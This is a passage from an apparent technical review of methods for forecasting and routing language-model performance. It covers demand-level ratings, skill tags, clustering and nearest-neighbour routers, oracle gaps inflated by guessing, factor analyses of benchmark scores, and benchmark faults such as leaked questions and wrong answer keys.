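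The system depends on GPT-4o's ratings of what each question requires, and these are sometimes wrong. For a question on the results of fertilization, GPT-4o rated the knowledge of applied science required at level 4, while human raters put it at 0, perhaps because the question is about biology, which has its own scale.

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of a panel of five people, who rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings match exactly and about 0 when they are as scattered as random ones. GPT-4o's agreement with the panel averaged 0.86, slightly higher than the 0.83 among the five people before their discussion. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve. On the spatial reasoning scale, the panel and GPT-4o both rated more than half of the sampled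 questions 0.

The result might also be partly circular, because GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models, and its own results were the easiest to predict. If GPT-4o rates questions as hard when it tends to get them wrong, its ratings would contain information about its own answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ratings from DeepSeek-V3. The average AUC was almost unchanged (0.835 on new questions and 0.739 on new benchmarks), and GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict. With ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the averages fell to 0.803 and 0.714. The choice of rater therefore matters little as long as the rater is good enough, and circularity can't explain most of the result.

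### Problems with the scales themselves

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* raises several objections to treating each scale separately. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in mathematics but only 1 in natural science, and it fails a question that demands 4 in mathematics and 3 in natural science. It probably failed because it didn't know enough science. But because the question's demand is higher in mathematics, the failure lowers the model's mathematics score and doesn't count towards natural science at all.

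Abilities can also substitute for one another. A question might ask for the distance between two villages and supply several documents for calculating it. A rater would give the question high levels for attention and mathematics, but a model that already knows the distance needs neither. The random forests can learn some of these substitutions from data, but the curves and the formula can't.

The top of the scale is a more pressing problem, because the battery contains no questions above level 5. Zhou and colleagues define ability as the level at which a model succeeds half the time. The strongest models succeed more often than that even at level 5, so the program has to extend the curve to higher levels, where it has no data. An error in the curve's steepness can then change the estimated ability by more than a level. If a model gets 80% of the level 5 questions right, its estimated ability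 is 6.4 with a steepness of 1 and 7.8 with a steepness of 0.5.

According to the same analysis, which covers 21 models but no Claude models, at least one model has now passed level 5 on every scale. Microsoft reports that GPT-5 also shows gains over standard models, but gives no figures. The main forecasting results still cover only the original 15 models, which are far behind the best models of late 2026.

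Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for the hardest questions, from level 5 to level 10 and above, without changing the existing ratings. They also suggest adding questions from very difficult benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. This would probably restore the differences between strong models, if raters can still judge what these questions require.

Agent tasks are harder to add. Every question in the battery is text with a single text answer, and the models had no tools. An agent that repairs a program may read files, run tests and correct its own mistakes over several hours. The volume scale would reflect the length of the job, but no scale covers using tools or recovering from errors. The agent's success also depends on the software around the model. Zhou and colleagues reply that anyone can write new rubrics and add them to the set. That is plausible, but forecasts for agents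 would also need a new battery.

### Tagging questions with skills

A simpler method is to record which skills a question requires without measuring how much of each. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use it for routing in *InferenceDynamics*. GPT-4o-mini lists the abilities each question requires, from a fixed set of seven that includes reasoning, coding and following instructions. It also names the relevant areas of knowledge, without a fixed list, and a program merges areas with similar names.

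Both lists are in order of importance, and each item gets half the weight of the one before it. If a question has two areas of knowledge, chemistry and then algebra, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose one model has average scores of 80% on past chemistry questions and 60% on algebra, and another has 70% and 90%. Their weighted scores are 73% and 77%, so the router ranks the second model higher on knowledge, even though the first is better at chemistry, the main subject. The router scores abilities in the same way and adds the two scores.

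Adding a new model requires no training, only running it on the 20 datasets that supply the past scores. MODEL-SAT has the same advantage, but Shi and colleagues object that its fixed list of abilities can't adapt to new areas. Their own list of abilities is also fixed, and shorter, but their method can add new areas of knowledge as questions about them come in.

They tested the router with eight models on four benchmarks that were not among the 20 datasets:

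| Choice of model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BigGenBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.3 | 72.2 | 82.6 | 48.8 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (tied for best single model) | 82.8 | 75.8 | 80.9 | 53.8 | 73.3 |
| InferenceDynamics | 80.9 | 77.8 | 84.3 | 55.6 | 74.6 |
| Best model per dataset | 82.8 | 76.3 | 85.4 | 53.8 | 74.6 |

On average, the router beat the best single model by about 1.3 points and matched the score from picking the best model for each dataset. These margins are small. The GPQA set has 198 questions, and the router beat the best model there by three. On MMLU-Pro, by far the largest of the four benchmarks, the router did worse than using Gemini for every question.

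Using only areas of knowledge gave an average of 73.8, and using only abilities gave 73.5, so most of the gain came from combining the two. With a penalty for expensive models, the router performed about as well as the best single model at nearly half the cost.

Tags don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones on the same subject. Both 17 + 25 and an olympiad problem would get the tags "mathematics" and "reasoning", so the router would send both to the same model. This matters less when the candidates are similar in overall strength, as these eight were, and more when the aim is to send easy questions to a cheap model or to estimate a model's chance of success. ADeLe's levels do capture difficulty, but nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same models and questions.

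### What a model tends to do

Success or failure depends on more than ability. A model may know the answer and refuse to give it. EvalTree, for example, wrongly classified GPT-4's refusals of toxic requests as a weakness in communication. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who include several members of the ADeLe team, argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a forecast also needs a model's propensities, its tendencies to behave in particular ways.

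More ability is never a disadvantage, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. They give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would try for the $500. Success requires a level of caution inside what they call an ideal band, and their formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for each edge of the band:

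P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (t − lower edge))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (upper edge − t)))

Here t is the model's propensity, s is the steepness, and A is a number that makes the highest point 1. If the band for this choice runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion, a model at −1 is in the middle and always succeeds. With their standard adjustments to the steepness, a model at 1, the upper edge, succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4%. If the upper edge is infinitely high, the second curve disappears and the formula becomes the usual one for ability.

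Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. To vary these, they gave models instructions ranging from extreme caution to extreme boldness. They then tested forecasts on 360 questions about events in time. For half of the questions, the accompanying text did not contain the answer, and the correct response was to say that it didn't. An overly bold model would invent answers to these, while an overly cautious one would decline questions it could have answered.

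GPT-4.1 rated how much boldness each question calls for, and adding these ratings to ADeLe's 18 scales raised the average AUC by about 0.02, for example from 0.673 to 0.689 for models with a neutral instruction. For GPT-4o with that instruction, the 18 scales alone had an AUC of 0.654, far below the 0.882 on ADeLe's full battery. The forecaster had many fewer questions to learn from, which probably explains part of the difference. But the questions were also much more alike, and predicting which date questions a model will get wrong is harder than predicting that it will do better on simple date questions than on olympiad mathematics.

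In a second test, they used six benchmarks from the ADeLe battery that were not designed with propensities in mind. Adding ratings for three propensities raised the AUC by only 0.0015 on familiar benchmarks, but by 0.019 on new ones. The AUC on new benchmarks rose for 10 of the 12 models, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007).

As in ADeLe's main experiment, the forecasters learned from ratings of the questions and each model's past results, but did not receive the model's measured propensities. The gain therefore shows that it helps to know what behaviour a question rewards. The experiment did not test whether adding a line such as "tends to answer even when the text doesn't contain the answer" to a written profile would improve forecasts. The models' default tendencies differed enough to make this worth testing. Without any instruction, their scores for risk aversion ranged from −2.79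 for Llama 3.2, a strong tendency to take risks, to 1.10 for one of the DeepSeek models.

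## The view that the kind of question explains most of what can be forecast

A forecaster can choose models well while knowing very little about them. For example, it can identify a question as being about programming and pick the model with the best record on programming questions, without an account of that model's typical mistakes, a vector of hidden skills or a rating of how much reasoning the question demands. Skeptics argue that this lookup provides nearly all the benefit that more elaborate systems have achieved so far.

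The skeptics' view still requires a simple profile, because someone has to test each model on each kind of question. This profile can be a table with a dozen rows, and the forecaster only has to find the right row and choose the model with the highest score. Improving on such a table requires predicting success on individual questions, as in the earlier example with eight questions, and the skeptics think forecasters have made little progress on that.

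### Several routers, one set of results

Results from different pools of models are hard to compare, so Li and colleagues compared several routers using one set of results from 20 models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 11,480 questions. The questions come from 15 datasets in mathematics, programming, logic, knowledge and emotion recognition. They trained the routers on 70% of the questions in each dataset and tested them on the other 30%, so every test question was new but came from a dataset used in training. The scores below are averages over five random splits, with each dataset weighted equally.

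| Choice of model | Parameters trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 7 billion | 61.3% |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | none | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 0.1 million | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 12 million | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT, rebuilt | 14 billion | 71.9% |
| Clustering | none | 71.9% |
| Best model per dataset | none | 73.1% |
| Per-question oracle | none | 91.6% |

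The four best routers scored within 1.7 points of one another, although they work in very different ways. GraphRouter, for example, represents questions, tasks and models as points in a network and predicts the links between them. The clustering method, which trains no neural network, scored 71.94% and MODEL-SAT 71.88%, a difference far too small to rank them.

On average, none of the routers did as well as using the best model for each dataset, a baseline that the original MODEL-SAT beat in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The shortfall is less serious than it looks, because almost half of MODEL-SAT's 1.2-point gap comes from AIME, a set of competition maths problems on which it scored 70.0% and the best model 78.9%. AIME has only 18 questions in each test split but counts as much towards the average as datasets with more than 300.

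On KORBench and BBH, two collections of logic problems, MODEL-SAT and clustering both beat the best single model for each dataset, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. BBH contains many different reasoning tasks, and one model is unlikely to be best at all of them, so the routers probably gained by telling these tasks apart. That fits the skeptical view if "kind of question" can mean something narrower than a dataset.

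The pattern was similar for 13 larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten harder datasets. GPT-5 alone averaged 66.0%, a version of the clustering method reached 68.6%, and using the best model for each dataset gave 69.2%.

This test could reveal little of MODEL-SAT's intended advantage, which is on tasks that no one has tested. When every test question comes from a dataset the routers have already seen, they can use each model's record on that dataset.

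### How clustering works

The clustering method first turns every training question into an embedding, then sorts the embeddings into 64 groups using k-means. This standard procedure places 64 centre points among the embeddings and assigns each question to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its questions, reassigns the questions, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

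With the two-number embeddings used earlier, the questions about a triangle (0.9, 0.1) and a cone (0.8, 0.2) would form a group centred at (0.85, 0.15). A question about a treaty (0.1, 0.9) would belong to another group. A new question about a sphere (0.7, 0.3) is much closer to the first group's centre, so the router would choose the model with the best record on the triangle and cone questions.

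Jitkrittum and colleagues' router uses the same idea. The groups in Li and colleagues' test are finer than the datasets but still broad, so the method loses detail about individual questions but gives more reliable averages. Each group has about 125 training questions on average, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 8.9 points for one of MODEL-SAT's 20-question core tasks.

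Clustering also works with crude embeddings. When Li and colleagues replaced an embedding model of 7 billion parameters with one of 23 million, clustering's score fell from 71.9% to 71.0%. With an old model that its publishers no longer recommend, it was 70.4%. EmbedLLM's score changed even less. If these routers depended on subtle differences between questions, a much weaker embedding should have hurt them more, but almost any embedding can separate programming problems from medical ones.

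### The questions that only a few models get right

The per-question oracle scored almost 20 points higher than the best router. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to questions that only a few models answer correctly. On 410 test questions, about 12% of the total, at most three of the 20 models were right. Clustering chose a model that answered correctly on only 24.6% of these questions, and EmbedLLM did so on 23.2%. Both did better than chance, since a random choice would succeed 5% to 15% of the time if one to three models were right.

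Li and colleagues see this as the main opportunity for better routers, which might learn to recognise when a rarely chosen specialist is needed. But a model can also be the only one with the right answer by luck. If 20 models guess at random on a question with four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. The oracle would score about 99.7% on a test made up of such questions, even though no model knew any of the answers.

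Guessing can also produce the pattern that looks like specialist knowledge. If all 20 models guess, then on about 22% of the questions, between one and three of them will be right.

GPQA, the set of very difficult science questions, has four options per question. The best of the 20 models scored 59.3% on it and the oracle 97.0%. That 97% is below what random guessers would achieve, so it is no evidence that some model knew the answer to nearly every question. (The real score can be lower because models don't guess independently. Several may fall for the same plausible wrong answer.)

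The gap between the best model and the oracle is largest where guessing is easiest:

| Dataset | Form of the answer | Best model | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | one of four options | 59.3% | 97.0% | 37.7 |
| EmoryNLP | an emotion from a short list | 39.6% | 76.5% | 36.9 |
| MELD | an emotion from a short list | 55.8% | 87.6% | 31.8 |
| HumanEval | a working program | 76.4% | 96.8% | 20.4 |
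| LiveCodeBench | a working program | 67.6% | 79.7% | 12.1 |
| AIME | a whole number up to 999 | 78.9% | 87.8% | 8.9 |

The first three rows have the largest gaps of all 15 datasets and together contribute 7.1 of the 18.5 points between the best model per dataset and the oracle. But guessing can't explain the whole difference, because the oracle also beat the best model by 20 points on HumanEval, where a program has to pass a series of tests and doing so by luck is almost impossible. Some of those 20 points may come from models that would fail on a second attempt, but others probably reflect real differences that a better forecaster could use.

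A larger pool of models raises the oracle's score even if the added models are weak. Lu and colleagues studied five benchmarks. The best router scored 11 to 14 points below the oracle on the four benchmarks with 9 to 13 models, and about 30 points below it on the one with 112.

Their majority vote over ten answers barely lowered the oracle's score, but it removes only answers that change between attempts. It still credits a model that always picks option B, whatever it says, when B is correct. The circle test that Zhang and colleagues used for MODEL-SAT's training data would catch such a model because it rotates the options. Counting only answers that stay correct under rotation would make the oracle a fairer upper limit for multiple-choice questions.

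### Nearest neighbours and the plateau

Nearest-neighbour forecasting is even simpler than clustering because it doesn't group the questions. It looks up the past questions most similar to the new one and checks how many each model solved. If model A solved 70 of the 100 most similar questions and model B solved 55, the forecast is 70% for A and 55% for B. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, this method came close to EmbedLLM's accuracy.

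A different Li argued for this method before the LLMRouterBench comparison, in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (2025). Li found that a well-tuned version matched and often outperformed trained routers on tasks that included some with images, because a model tends to perform similarly on questions with similar embeddings. When that is true, averaging over neighbours needs fewer examples than training a complicated forecaster.

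Lu and colleagues tested the claim on a larger scale, with 21 routing methods. The nearest-neighbour method ranked in the top three on each of the five benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 76.95%, against 77.01% for the best method, Zooter. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among those they could compare. They call this common limit the routing plateau.

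Some routers reach the plateau by making different choices. On one benchmark, some pairs of routers chose different models for up to 70% of the questions. But in a typical pair, exactly one of the two chosen models was right in only about 10% of those disagreements. In the rest, both were right or both were wrong. The cases with one right answer split almost evenly between the two routers, so their overall accuracy typically differed by about 0.3 points.

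Lu and colleagues explain this by saying that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. They looked separately at hard questions, defined as those that at most about 30% of the models (or three, in a small pool) answered correctly. The routers chose the strongest overall model about as often on these as on other questions, even though the correct answers came from a much wider range of models. Hard questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. Guessing inflates these shares too, since a lucky answer is most likely to matter when few models can answer without guessing.

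To test whether the routers had simply seen too few examples, Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 questions to 302,371, used a larger text encoder and adjusted the encoder as well as the router during training. Across eight routers, accuracy rose by 1.24 points on average, to 69.4%, which was still 13.3 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour method also reached 69.4% with the larger training set and encoder, without any adjustment of the encoder. It made each forecast by averaging across 750 neighbours, so the forecast describes a kind of question more than the particular one.

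Torti and colleagues tested the skeptical view most directly by giving a router only the name of the dataset that each question came from. This lookup was competitive with trained routers on both of their benchmarks. A version that also used the subject within a dataset, such as professional law in MMLU, was competitive too, and a nearest-neighbour method did only slightly better than that version. However, the lookup requires past results from the same dataset.

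None of these experiments compared a detailed profile with a simple one while keeping everything else the same. Most of the 21 routers that Lu and colleagues tested use no written profile. They learn about a fixed set of models from past results, and their only input is an embedding of the question. The plateau could therefore come from information missing from the embeddings, as Torti and colleagues' gains with vectors from inside a language model suggest.

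### How much of the gap is task type?

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) tried to measure how much of the gap between the best single model and the oracle comes from the kind of question. Lee tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 98 questions, each in English, Korean and Hindi, for a total of 294. The questions covered seven task types, including grade-school arithmetic, extracting data from documents and competitive programming.

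Lee ran every model on every question twice, with identical settings meant to make the answers repeatable. The score still changed for 5.4% of the 4,116 model-question pairs. To limit the effect of these changes, the main analysis counts a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly both times.

| Choice of model | Questions right, out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
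| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Per-question oracle | 274 |

Choosing a model by task type recovers 21 (72%) of the 29 questions that separate the best single model from the oracle. Seven of the remaining eight are programming problems. Choosing by language as well recovers two more.

A model can be weak overall and still be the right choice for one task type. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest total of the 14 models, 210, but it got 41 of the 42 arithmetic questions right. It answered all 14 of the English ones correctly, for less than a tenth of a cent in total. Lee's final table, which gives up some accuracy to save money, scores 262 for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5 scores 245 for $7.69. A variant that sends all the programming problems to the cheap Grok 4.3 scores 259 for $0.51.

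The 72% is probably too high, because Lee used the same questions to choose the best model for each task type and to score that choice. If 14 equally good models each had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others, the luckiest would get about 247 of 294 questions right. Picking the luckiest model separately for each of seven groups of 42 questions would give about 264. Task type would seem to explain the 17 extra correct answers, even though no model was better than another at any type.

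Real models' errors overlap much more than this. In Lee's data, every model failed the same 20 questions, which would almost never happen in the imaginary pool. Chance can therefore explain less, and the arithmetic and programming results look like real differences. But chance probably still accounts for some of the 21 questions. Lee acknowledges this problem but had too few questions to set some aside for a separate test.

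Lee also took the questions for each task type from a single dataset. The result could mean that models differ in ability at each type of task, or only that they differ on these particular datasets. A user with a new set of programming problems needs to know which is true. Telling which is true would require at least two datasets for each type.

The share that the kind of question explains also depends on how much luck the oracle's score includes. In Li and colleagues' data, choosing the best model for each dataset closes only 5.1 of the 23.6 points between the best single model and the oracle, or 22%. Their oracle picks from 20 models that answered each question once, so its score includes lucky answers. Lee's picks from 14 models and counts only repeated successes. The size of the gap to the oracle is therefore weak evidence about whether better profiles could help.

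### Forecasting success on a single question

Knowing the kind of question is much less useful for predicting whether a model will succeed than for choosing between models. In Li and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B's accuracy averages 69% and ranges from 39% on EmoryNLP to 95% on MathBench, a set of maths questions. If each dataset counts equally, forecasting 69% for every question would give a Brier score of 0.213. Forecasting the model's accuracy on the relevant dataset instead would lower the score to 0.190.

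That is an improvement of only 11%, so almost nine-tenths of the variation in this model's success is between questions from the same dataset. Some of it is random, but much of it probably reflects difficulty. Qwen3-8B can do 68% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, but the name of the dataset doesn't help a user predict whether the model can write a particular program.

Question embeddings contain a little of this information. Torti and colleagues found that, even within a single subject, neighbouring questions were closer in difficulty than randomly chosen ones, though the effect was small on one of the two benchmarks. ADeLe's demand levels describe difficulty more directly. Li and colleagues and Lee included neither approach in their comparisons. Better forecasts of difficulty might not improve routing, because knowing that a question is hard for every model makes the forecasts more accurate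 but doesn't change which model to choose.

The model itself can also be asked whether it will succeed, which requires no profile, but Barkan and colleagues found every model they tested overconfident. Lu and colleagues suggest letting candidate models begin the task, then giving the router part of their answers or an estimate of their confidence after a first attempt. An attempt could reveal a difficulty that isn't apparent from the question, such as a proof that stalls at the second step. However, several models would have to start every question, which would lose some of the savings from choosing in advance.

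## Do benchmark results reflect abilities that carry over to other tasks?

Forecasting from a profile relies on the tested tasks and other tasks sharing some causes of success. A model that does well at geometry because it can carry out long chains of reasoning will probably do well at logic puzzles too, but if it has memorised the geometry questions, its score doesn't predict how it will do on logic puzzles, or even on other geometry questions. The profile would show the same score, say 85% on geometry, in both cases, so researchers look for common causes indirectly, by checking which scores rise and fall together across many models.

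### Early evidence for shared abilities

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Maimon and colleagues later used the same method to identify their eight skills. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores: comprehension (33%), language modelling, or predicting the next word in a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Most of the models were from the GPT-3 era, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

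Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) but worse at language modelling (r = −0.50), which a single overall ability would not explain. Still, the three factors are less certain than the percentages make them seem. The researchers call the statistical fit "somewhat poor", which they expected with so few models. The factors' names are also imprecise. Two tests of deductive reasoning depended only weakly on the reasoning factor, while BBQ, a test for social bias, depended on it more than almost any other task did.

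Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a similar structure to predict results on harder tasks. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. An observational scaling law uses the model's scores on standard benchmarks instead. Ruan and colleagues started with the scores of 77 models and applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. It replaces a table of scores with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. One sum, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. If S1, S2 and S3 are a model's values for these sums, the forecast is:

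score on the harder task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b1 × S1 + b2 × S2 + b3 × S3)))

The numbers a, b1, b2 and b3 come from the results of weaker models on the harder task. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, which can make progress look sudden. If each step up in ability doubles the odds of success, models on the first three steps might score 3%, 6% and 11%, and a model on the eighth would score 80%.

In the standard version of the test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The forecasts were accurate even for tasks on which ability had seemed to appear without warning. In May 2024, the researchers also published forecasts for models that did not yet exist. Four months later, these proved accurate for new models such as Llama 3.1 405B, so it is unlikely that the method had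 just been tuned to known results. On two agent benchmarks, they predicted GPT-4's overall score from those of weaker models. That evidence is more limited because they held out only the top 10% of models on each benchmark for testing.

Fitting each curve requires weaker models' results on the harder task, so the forecasts were for new models on a dataset that other models had already been tested on. A user whose task has never been tried on any model has no results to fit a curve to.

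### What newer scores show

Later studies tend to find one dominant factor instead of three. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu points out in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) that the number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop adding them. It also depends on the tests, and according to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies disagree partly because their tests cover too narrow a range of abilities.

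Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. More than three-quarters of the possible scores were missing, and they estimated these most accurately by describing each model with two numbers. One tracks overall strength, and the other separates domains, with coding and long documents at one end and competition maths and web searches by agents at the other. When they hid half of each model's scores, their program, BenchPress, predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

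Another test of BenchPress imitated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, BenchPress used only scores from models released earlier, plus one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The figure for ten understates the error, because the known scores count as predictions with an error of zero. A model in the table has 31 published scores on average. With ten of those errors set to zero, the median of all 31 is the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors, and the other 15 predictions are further off.

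A language model can make similar forecasts from scores given as text. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the results of the five models most similar to the one it was forecasting, with all names hidden. Its median error was 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's. With the real names, the error fell to 3.5, possibly because GPT-5.5 had memorized published results. However, these forecasts were of benchmark averages, which are easier to predict than success on a single instruction.

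The dominant factor partly reflects when models were released. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 if they were in the same category, such as maths, and 0.68 if they weren't. But it warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, does worse than Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks that include both models will tend to correlate even if the benchmarks test unrelated abilities.

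Zhu measured this effect using 96 combinations of a recent model and a setting, all scored on the same 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting every score for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. This change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

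A profile's overall level is therefore a good guide to whether a new model will beat an old one, but users usually choose between models released within a few months of each other, and for them smaller differences matter more. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one of these differences. General capability captured about half of the variation in Epoch AI's data. The next component, the "Claudiness" of the title, combined strength on agent tasks with weakness in vision and advanced maths, and the five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models. The component is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

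Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominance of general capability. A single underlying ability might determine performance on every task, or the abilities might be separate, with developers improving all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation, but forecasts for new tasks would differ. If there is a single ability, a strong model should do well even at a task its developer never considered, such as finding mistakes in knitting patterns. If the abilities are separate, the model might do badly at that task despite an excellent profile. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence that the abilities are separate.

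### How the choice of test changes the answer

The apparent accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on which results the experimenter hides from the predictor. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. Each result is one model's score on one task, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. They trained a small neural network to predict these scores from the model's family and size, the task's name and the number of examples. When they hid results at random, the network explained over 95% of the variation in the hidden scores.

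That test is easy because the network can often predict a model's score with two worked examples from the same model's scores on the same task with one and three. In the hardest version, Ye and colleagues hid every result for some model families on some tasks, and the figure fell to 86%. They never hid a task or a family completely. If they hid PaLM's results on a group of logic tasks, for example, the training data still included PaLM's results on other tasks and other families' results on the logic tasks. The network could not have made an informed forecast for a new task, because its only information about a task was the name.

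Even the 86% may come largely from some tasks being harder than others for every model. Moayeri and colleagues' correlations between skills have the same problem. Always predicting a task's average score across models could explain much of the variation without showing which model is better.

Ye and colleagues also looked for a small set of tasks from which the network could best predict a new model family's results on the rest, which is essentially the problem of choosing core tasks. Eight tasks found by a computer search, or 16 picked at random, worked as well as the 24 in BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult tasks. Sets that covered many kinds of task did well. This suggests that variety matters more than difficulty in core tasks, and gives a reason to doubt MODEL-SAT's choice of 50 categories from one multiple-choice benchmark.

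Totals are also easier to predict than single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested forecasts based on the amount of computing power and data used in training, again with models that are now old. In extrapolations to models trained with up to ten times as much computing power, forecasts of overall benchmark scores were off by an average of 6 percentage points. For individual tasks, more than half of the forecasts had errors below 10%, but some were much further off, especially on multiple-choice tasks. An average can hide such errors because they partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each off by about 15 points in unrelated directions, the forecast for their average will be off by only about 3. A person who consults a profile about one task doesn't benefit from this averaging.

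### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, says that tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with tests of different abilities. If two maths benchmarks correlate no more strongly than a maths benchmark and a geography quiz, the "maths" score in a profile may only measure how good a model is at benchmarks. Epoch AI found the expected difference, but it was small, with correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% offered any evidence about construct validity.

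Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after an adjustment for model size. Kearns then compared ordinary factor analysis and Ruan and colleagues' principal components with a new method, the structured capabilities model. In simplified form, it is:

ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder
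converted score = loadings × abilities + task-specific error

The error term accounts for quirks of individual tasks, such as a confusing answer format. Principal component analysis has no such term, so it mixes these quirks into the estimated abilities. Kearns also converts scores to log-odds, after adjusting for guessing. Without that adjustment, a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much on the log-odds scale as a rise from 50% to 55%.

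With ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it. With the structured model, the three main factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis also reports a version that used the converted scores but left out size, and its factors explained nearly the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by model size, but it seems to have disappeared mainly because the scores were converted, and including size made little difference.

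Kearns also tested the program's forecasts by leaving out one task at a time. The program estimated abilities from the other 18 tasks. It then used the weakest 80% of results on the omitted task to estimate how performance on that task depended on those abilities, and predicted the strongest 20%.

| Basis of the forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
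| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Both sets of ability estimates predicted performance better than model size alone on all 19 tasks. This is good evidence that a language model's results on some tasks help predict its results on others, even when its size is known. The evidence for the structured model is much weaker. Its lead over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that lead comes from a single task about sequences of events. All 19 tasks are also multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show that the abilities carry over to writing a report or repairing a program.

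Zhu's study of newer models used 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or jobs that require many steps with tools. These four did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks. A single average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%, but the single average did better when Zhu used forecasting methods based on decision trees. The 11 benchmarks included the other three work-related ones, so the result doesn't show that academic tests alone can predict professional work.

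### Leaked questions, wrong answer keys and ceilings

A benchmark can test the right ability and still give misleading scores. Its questions may have leaked into a model's training data, some of its official answers may be wrong, or it may be so easy that strong models all score near the maximum. Suppose model X gets 90% of new questions right and model Y gets 80%. The table shows their expected scores on a test of 100 questions with four options each.

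| Test | Model X | Model Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Y has memorised 40 leaked questions | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| 6 official answers are wrong | 84.8% | 75.6% | 9.2 points |
| Both models always get 80 easy questions right | 98% | 96% | 2 points |

Leaks are the most dangerous problem for a forecaster because they can raise one model's score without raising another's. With 60 leaked questions, Y would score 92% and look like the better model. A router would then send Y questions that X should answer, and no one could detect the mistake from the score alone.

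Errors in the answer key lower both models' scores, but they lower the stronger model's score more, because more of its correct answers are marked wrong. The example assumes that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options, so it occasionally matches an error in the key. A model that knew every correct answer would score 94%. To score higher, a model would have to repeat the key's errors, perhaps because it had memorised them.

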